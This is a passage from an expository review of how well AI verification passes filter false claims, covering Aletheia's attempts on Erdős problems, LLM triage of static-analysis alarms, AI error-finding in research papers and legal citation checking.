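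When the models checked the full text of each cited paper separately, they flagged most of their own exaggerations. Zyskind then built a fixed answer from the model's judgment and these separate checks. This raised Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%.

The validation pass in MEvince gave the model nothing new to read, but here the model had to go back to the full papers. The fixed answer also kept it from being vague about a judgment it had already made correctly. We can't calculate the share of false positives removed from this improvement, because the 95% measures how clearly the answers stated that a question was open. A system that called every question open would have scored 100% on these 40 questions. In a separate test where Zyskind supplied papers that did answer the question, the models' ordinary answers reflected this 88–100% of the time.

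### From 700 open problems to five new answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent based on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia writes solutions and checks them, in ordinary mathematical language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe what people found when they reviewed the solutions that passed Aletheia's checks.

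| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's check | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 solutions that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so the precision of Aletheia's check was 31.5% if any correct proof counts. Precision falls to 6.5% if the proof has to answer the intended question, and to 2.5% if the answer also has to be new.

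The check was still useful, because the team didn't have enough experts to grade solutions to all 700 problems. But the figures don't include grades for the 488 solutions that failed it, so we don't know how many correct ones it discarded. If all 488 were wrong, the check removed 78% of the wrong solutions, and passing it multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 4.6. Both figures are upper limits, because any correct solution among the 488 would lower them.

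Another 50 solutions were valid proofs, but they answered questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Some problems had lost a condition when someone copied them, and others used terms with more than one accepted meaning. Many of these solutions were trivial. A formal proof checker such as Lean wouldn't have helped, because it can't check whether a formal statement, of Fermat's Last Theorem for example, is the intended one.

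The experts spent longest checking whether the 13 remaining answers were new, and found that eight were not. Aletheia had found five of those eight in published work and worked out the other three itself, apparently without knowing that solutions existed. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, apparently without its authors noticing. The number of apparently new answers had been as high as nine before this search, and Feng and colleagues warn that further searching could reduce it again.

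*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Formal proofs avoid flawed arguments but limit which problems a system can attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an agent that searched for formal proofs of the 353 Erdős problems that people had translated into formal statements. It resolved nine. The same paper describes a more careful way of grading ordinary proofs, in which 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, with two or three referees for each submission.

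Aletheia's results are a year old, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, with only three early withdrawals, also suggest improvement, although they haven't had a comparable expert review.

### Why some passes remove so much more

The next table compares the passes for which we can calculate or estimate a removal rate. The proposer is a conventional scanner in the first four rows and a language model in the last two.

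| Study | Proposer | Checker | Evidence the checker sees | False positives removed | True findings lost | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, basic request | Tencent's scanner | Language model | The flagged code | 26–52% | 16–38% | 24% → 26–29% |
| Du and colleagues, LLM4PFA | Tencent's scanner | Model with program analysis | Code and the conditions for reaching the bug | 94–98% | 12–25% | 24% → 83–93% |
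| Ameen and colleagues | Semgrep | Language model | The source file | 89% | 3% | 69% → 95% |
| Sun and colleagues, single requests, detailed instructions | Burp Suite | Language model | A fresh reply from the website | 48% | 23% | 77% → 83% |
| She and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed rules | The same report | About 9% | About 2% | 37% → 38% |
| Feng and colleagues | Aletheia | Aletheia's own checker | The written proof | At most 78% | Unknown | At least 9% → 32% |

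The best results seem to come mainly from new evidence. At Tencent, with the same alarms and models, GPT-4o removed 45% of false alarms without information about the rest of the program and 98% with it. By contrast, the validation pass in MEvince had only the passages that GPT-4o had already used.

The number of false positives a validation pass removes also depends on which mistakes are left to find. Semgrep may flag a database query that contains user input even if an earlier line has made the input safe, and a model that reads the whole file can easily dismiss that alarm. In MEvince, GPT-4o had already compared each technique with similar ones and seen what evidence the technique required. The remaining false labels had already passed one careful check, so a second, similar check had less to remove.

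The earlier stages of MEvince seem to have raised precision more than its final pass did. When GPT-4o received descriptions of likely techniques along with the report, its precision was 0.191 and its recall 0.424. The full MEvince system doubled that precision but lowered recall, and the final pass contributed only 0.018 of the increase in precision. Such a pass might improve a weaker system more.

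The type of claim probably matters too. Whether a line of code can divide by zero has a definite answer that a model can find with the right information, but deciding whether a passage describes one attack technique or a closely related one often takes judgment. No study here varied the evidence, the proposer and the type of claim separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Most claimed connections are more like the labels in MEvince than the alarms at Tencent. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed connections with 20 real ones, a pass with the error rates of LLM4PFA and GPT-4o would leave 15 real connections and about 20 false ones. A pass like MEvince's would leave nearly all 20 real ones and about 890 false ones.

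### Finding errors in research papers

Models can also check people's claims. When a model reviews a research paper, every error it misses is a false claim that passes the check.

In 2025, models were poor at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with known errors. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). That paper tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT with mistakes in equations or proofs. With one request per paper, the model found more than half of the 29 errors. The improvement is large, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the older one appears to cover all the subjects in SPOT.

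According to the paper from Google, the preprint server arXiv could have caught more than half of these errors by running one such request on every submission. That may be right, but finding errors in 26 faulty papers doesn't show how many errors the request would falsely report in sound papers.

False positives are hard to count in real papers because nobody has a complete list of the errors. SPOT counts any error missing from its own list as a false positive, so a model loses precision when it finds a real but unlisted error. Planting errors helps only partly, because researchers know which errors they added but not which ones were already there.

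In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so they often missed different errors. Litvak didn't measure false positives, which would also add up when a user combines several systems. If each of five systems raised four different false flags per paper, the user would have 20 to check.

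All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Missing omissions is a serious weakness when checking patterns, because one result picked from 20 tests looks the same as a result from a single test if the paper leaves out the other 19.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a larger test on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 46% of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 24.5%. All 11 models together found 90% of the issues. Each model gave the right severity and type for only 41–56% of the issues it found.

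The average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the overclaims, which are claims stronger than the mathematics supports. Of these errors, overclaims are the most similar to false connections, because the conclusion can be too strong even when each statement behind it is accurate.

Reading a paper in a more organized way can help models find errors in its claims, reasoning and experiments. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a system called OpenAIReview, which kept a running summary as it read, found 10–18 percentage points more of the planted errors of these kinds than the same models did with a plain request. For errors in mathematical symbols, which are often visible in a single line, recall rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%.

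### Missed findings or wasted work

A user can often make a checker stricter, but it then usually raises more false flags. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot faulty citations in legal documents. They caught nearly all the easy ones. On the hardest, they caught 36.5–60.6% in court opinions and 51.5–82.7% in lawyers' briefs. Recall fell sharply when a citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it. When given stronger instructions to consult the cited page, the models caught more faults but also flagged more sound citations. No model combined high recall on the hard examples with few false flags.

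In the Tencent results, LLM4PFA keeps about 92 real bugs and 20 false alarms with Claude, and about 79 real bugs and seven false alarms with GPT-4o. Choosing Claude therefore means about 13 more of each. At 20 minutes each, the extra false alarms would take reviewers a little over four hours, which is little work for 13 more real bugs. A laboratory that needed three months to test each surviving connection would spend more than three years on 13 false ones, so it might reasonably prefer the stricter filter, GPT-4o.
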